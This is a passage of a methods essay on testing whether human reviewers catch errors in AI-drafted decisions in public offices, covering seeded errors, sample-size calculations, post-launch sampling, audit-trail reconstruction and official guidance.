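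Reviewers who don't see the AI's answers can't reject them, so comparing the groups requires a measure that applies to every group. The simplest is the share of correct decisions on items where the AI's answer is wrong. The score of the reviewers who don't see the AI's answers shows how well people do on those items without them.

A small office could have every reviewer work under all four conditions, with different files each time. This needs fewer people because each reviewer's results are compared with her own. But people who have just used links may treat their absence as a warning, as some participants told Kim and colleagues. Assigning a separate group to each condition is closer to real use, where a tool either has links or doesn't.

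### What to measure

The office should separately report error detection, false alarms, review time and how often reviewers open the links, because an improvement in one can hide a problem in another. For example, a reviewer can catch every error by rejecting everything, or work quickly and avoid false alarms by approving everything.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for checking the work of AI agents. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring the share of errors they catch. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often felt very confident after missing a defect, and seeing the results of the previous round did not correct this.

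Reviewers may also notice an error without acting on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings about as often for planted errors (21%) as for correct ratings (17%). The office should measure the final decision as well as any doubts the reviewer expresses, because the decision is what affects the person concerned.

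Software should count how often reviewers open links, since people may not remember or admit how little they checked. Someone should test the counter before anyone relies on it. In an experiment on financial reports in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer's searches for three companies failed because their names contained a hidden character. The same fault could make a careful human reviewer seem to have checked too little.

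### Why agreement is not accuracy

To know which decisions are right, the office needs answers from people who have not seen the AI's output. Counting the reviewers' own decisions as correct saves work but does not meet this requirement. *Human-in-the-Loop AI-Assisted Full Text Review for Safety Evidence Identification* (Nowak, Borowiack and colleagues) reports 97.87% accuracy for a tool that decides which medical papers belong in a drug safety review. That accuracy was measured against the decisions of an experienced reviewer who saw the tool's suggestions with highlighted passages and accepted or rejected them.

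That figure measures agreement. If a is the share of right suggestions, f the share of right suggestions that the reviewer rejects, and e the error detection rate, then:

Agreement = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − e)

Suppose a reviewer never rejects a correct suggestion. If 2% of the tool's suggestions are wrong and she catches them all, she agrees with the tool 98% of the time and no errors remain. If 20% are wrong and she catches only one in ten, she still agrees 98% of the time, but 18% of the final decisions are wrong. A reviewer who accepts every suggestion without reading it would agree 100% of the time.

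Nowak and colleagues had compared the tool with independent answers in earlier studies, and they present this one as a test of how reviewers use it. The tool may well be excellent, but we can't tell that from the 97.87%. Any office that judges a tool by how rarely its staff overrule it has the same problem.

### How many errors a test needs

The size of a test depends on the number of errors in it, not the number of files. Two conventions determine how many. At 80% power, a test will detect a real difference of the expected size four times out of five. With a 5% threshold, it will report a difference only one time in twenty when none exists. To tell the detection rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> apart, each group needs n independent errors, where p is the average of the two rates:

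n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))]² / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)²

| Detection rates | Errors per group | Cases per group if 4% contain an error | Cases per group if 20% contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 75% | About 30 | 750 | 150 |
| 75% and 85% | About 250 | 6,250 | 1,250 |

The first row is roughly the gap between explanations and the full article in the CSIRO experiment. The second is a gap that might separate two decent tools.

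Seeded errors are useful mainly because they reduce the number of cases a test needs. To find 250 natural errors at a rate of 4%, an office would need about 6,250 cases, and independent readers would have to determine the right answer in each one. With three readers who each take 14 minutes per case, as in the Los Angeles audit, that would take almost 4,400 hours. Seeding an error into one case in five cuts the number of cases to 1,250.

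The formula assumes that every error is an independent test, but a careful reviewer will catch more than her share and a careless one fewer. If each reviewer judges m errors, the office has to multiply n by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

ρ measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if catching one error doesn't predict whether she will catch the next, and 1 if each reviewer catches either all or none. With ten errors per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, the number of errors required rises from 250 to 475, which takes 48 reviewers per group. With 50 errors per reviewer, it rises to 1,475, which takes 30 reviewers per group. With fewer than about 25 reviewers per group, no number of errors is enough. The 0.1 is an assumption, and an office should estimate the real value in a small trial.

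A test can also include too few errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained errors. epocrates reports that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with them adequately, and according to Medical Economics, all but one sent at least one reply containing an error. These results are worrying, but the 80 judgments concern only four errors, and four others might have been much easier or harder to spot. Using many errors and showing each one to only a few reviewers is better.

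A test with four groups also involves several comparisons, and each could produce a false result. Correcting for four comparisons raises the number of errors needed from 250 to about 355. Testing whether links help more with an answer than without one takes about twice as many errors per group as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups.

Most offices could still run a modest test. If each group had 20 reviewers and each reviewer judged ten cases, two of which contained a seeded error, each group would judge 40 errors. That is enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 40% and 75%. At four minutes a case, each of the 80 reviewers would need about 40 minutes. All four groups could use the same 200 cases, which three independent readers would need about 140 hours in total to read. The whole test would take under 200 hours, or about a tenth of the time that the Los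 Angeles court spends on debt requests in a year. A test that could tell 75% from 85% would be too expensive for most offices, so vendors, research funders or several courts together should pay for it.

### Choosing and planting the errors

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for testing AI judgment in science that also suits reviewers. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and makes one known change to a second copy. In the benefit appeal, the correct output would state that the employer offered part-time hours from March. The tester could change this to "she went back to part-time work in March" and leave the link as it was. Because the two versions differ only in that statement, any difference in reviewers' decisions comes from the change.

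The detection rate depends largely on which errors the tester plants. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), AI systems looked for errors that researchers had inserted into scientific papers, and nearly all of them caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones. A vendor could therefore get a higher detection rate by planting obvious errors. The office should set the mix of errors before the test and base it on the mistakes it found when testing the output alone.

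The mix of planted errors must include omissions. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions.

People can also become less likely to notice a problem when an AI fails to flag it. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which ten British readers of breast scans examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high number of errors, but it suggests that a tool could pass a test that includes no AI omissions and still make reviewers worse at catching them.

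Seeded errors can also be unrealistically frequent. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* notes that this rate is far higher than in clinical use. People may be more alert when they keep finding errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The numbers are small, but they suggest that tests with errors close together overstate how well reviewers catch them.

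Other features of a seeded test can make reviewers catch fewer errors than they would in real work, since participants know that nobody will lose a home if they skim. An office should therefore trust the test more for ranking the four groups than for predicting how many errors its staff will catch in everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for relying mostly on artificial tasks and indirect measures. The criticism is fair, but an office has no affordable way to measure detection before launch without planting errors. It can make the test less artificial by spacing the errors out and mixing them into ordinary work.

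### Checking after launch

Once the tool is in use, the office should check randomly chosen outputs instead of waiting for complaints. About 460 checks are enough to estimate a 5% failure rate to within two percentage points. If the office finds no serious faults in the first 300 checks, the true rate of serious faults is probably below 1%.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes records for AI companies that would also work in other offices. For each sampled output, the company notes whether and how a person reviewed it, how serious any defects were and how long they took to discover. Time to discovery is especially useful for review decisions because a mistake found the same day may harm nobody.

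*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a two-month hospital pilot in which physicians rated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted clinic notes. They looked for omissions, hallucinations, bias and material that did not belong, and scored each error for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. The vendor also supplied the share of text that physicians edited. This share is easy to collect but is an unreliable measure of accuracy, because physicians may edit a note heavily just to fix clumsy wording, or may leave errors uncorrected.

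Part of the sample needs a separate check for omissions. The checker should read the whole file and list the material facts before opening the output, as in the first test. This is slow, so an office might do it for one sampled case in five and concentrate on long files.

Reversals on appeal provide evidence from outside the office, but they arrive late and don't cover people who never appeal. The most useful step is to read the successful appeals and record whether the decisive fact was in the file and whether the AI omitted or misstated it. If some teams get the tool before others, the office can also compare their reversal rates.

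Testing with seeded errors can continue after launch as long as the software reveals each error before the decision takes effect, because letting one affect a real applicant would be indefensible.

### Reconstructing a decision from the record

A final test checks the audit trail by using it. The office picks, say, 20 decisions at random and gives an outsider only the stored records. The outsider could be an auditor or a lawyer who represents applicants, and tries to answer these questions:

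1. What did the AI produce, word for word?
2. Which pages did it receive?
3. What did the reviewer see, and which links did she open?
4. What did she change before deciding?

For a few of the cases, the office should record the reviewer's screen during the review, with her agreement, so that it can later check the outsider's answers. The office measures the share of questions the outsider answers correctly and how long the outsider takes. Time matters because a record that nobody can interpret in a day is of little use to an applicant with a two-week deadline.

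The tool's original output has to be kept because a second run may differ and vendors replace models. The record has to include the model's version and instructions, the retrieved pages and the text on the reviewer's screen. A complete record can show whether the model received the page it cited, but it can't prove that the model relied on it.

The test would reveal gaps that aren't visible in a written policy, such as Axon's software not storing the notes officers type. It is better to find such gaps before a trial.

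### What official guidance asks for

Official and professional guidance now covers parts of this procedure:

| Guidance | Before use | During use | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) | A pilot against current practice, with success criteria fixed in advance, and independent validation of higher-risk tools | Monitoring of error rates, and a full reassessment of higher-risk tools every year | Voluntary advice for American criminal justice agencies |
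| ICO's *Human review* | A test plan with the sampling method and size, target accuracy and tolerances | A log of overruled AI decisions, with reasons | The UK data protection regulator's advice on meeting the law |
| EU AI Act's *Article 14* | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Oversight that prevents or reduces risks to health, safety and rights | Law, from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III |

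The council's framework is the most practical of the three. Under it, agencies should show staff the information behind each recommendation, test diverse cases and formally decide whether to proceed. For higher-risk tools, they should also keep complete audit trails that people can use in appeals. A reconstruction test would show whether an agency has them. In September 2026 the council published three worked examples, including one on software that drafts police reports. Roberts (2026) introduces them in *Critical Case Studies*.

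The instructions for pilots tell agencies to compare the tool with current practice, but not to measure how many wrong outputs their staff catch. Agencies instead publish how often staff overrule the tool. A 2% override rate, like 98% agreement, could mean either that the tool is rarely wrong or that staff miss its errors.

The ICO advises organizations to give reviewers manageable caseloads. It also offers "mystery shopping" as an option, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information. This seems to test whether reviewers stand by their own judgment. The ICO should also recommend deliberately planting errors to test whether reviewers notice them.

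Both bodies also rely on training, which is sensible but needs testing. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but it shows that a training certificate is no evidence that staff will catch errors.

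British rules may become more specific. In March 2026 the regulator, the ICO, published a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code on AI. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the draft emphasizes that for a decision to fall outside the rules on automated decisions, human involvement must be active and not tokenistic. The detection rate for planted errors would be direct evidence of whether reviewers are actively involved. If an office's reviewers approve nearly every planted error, it will struggle to argue that they do more than sign off the machine's decisions.
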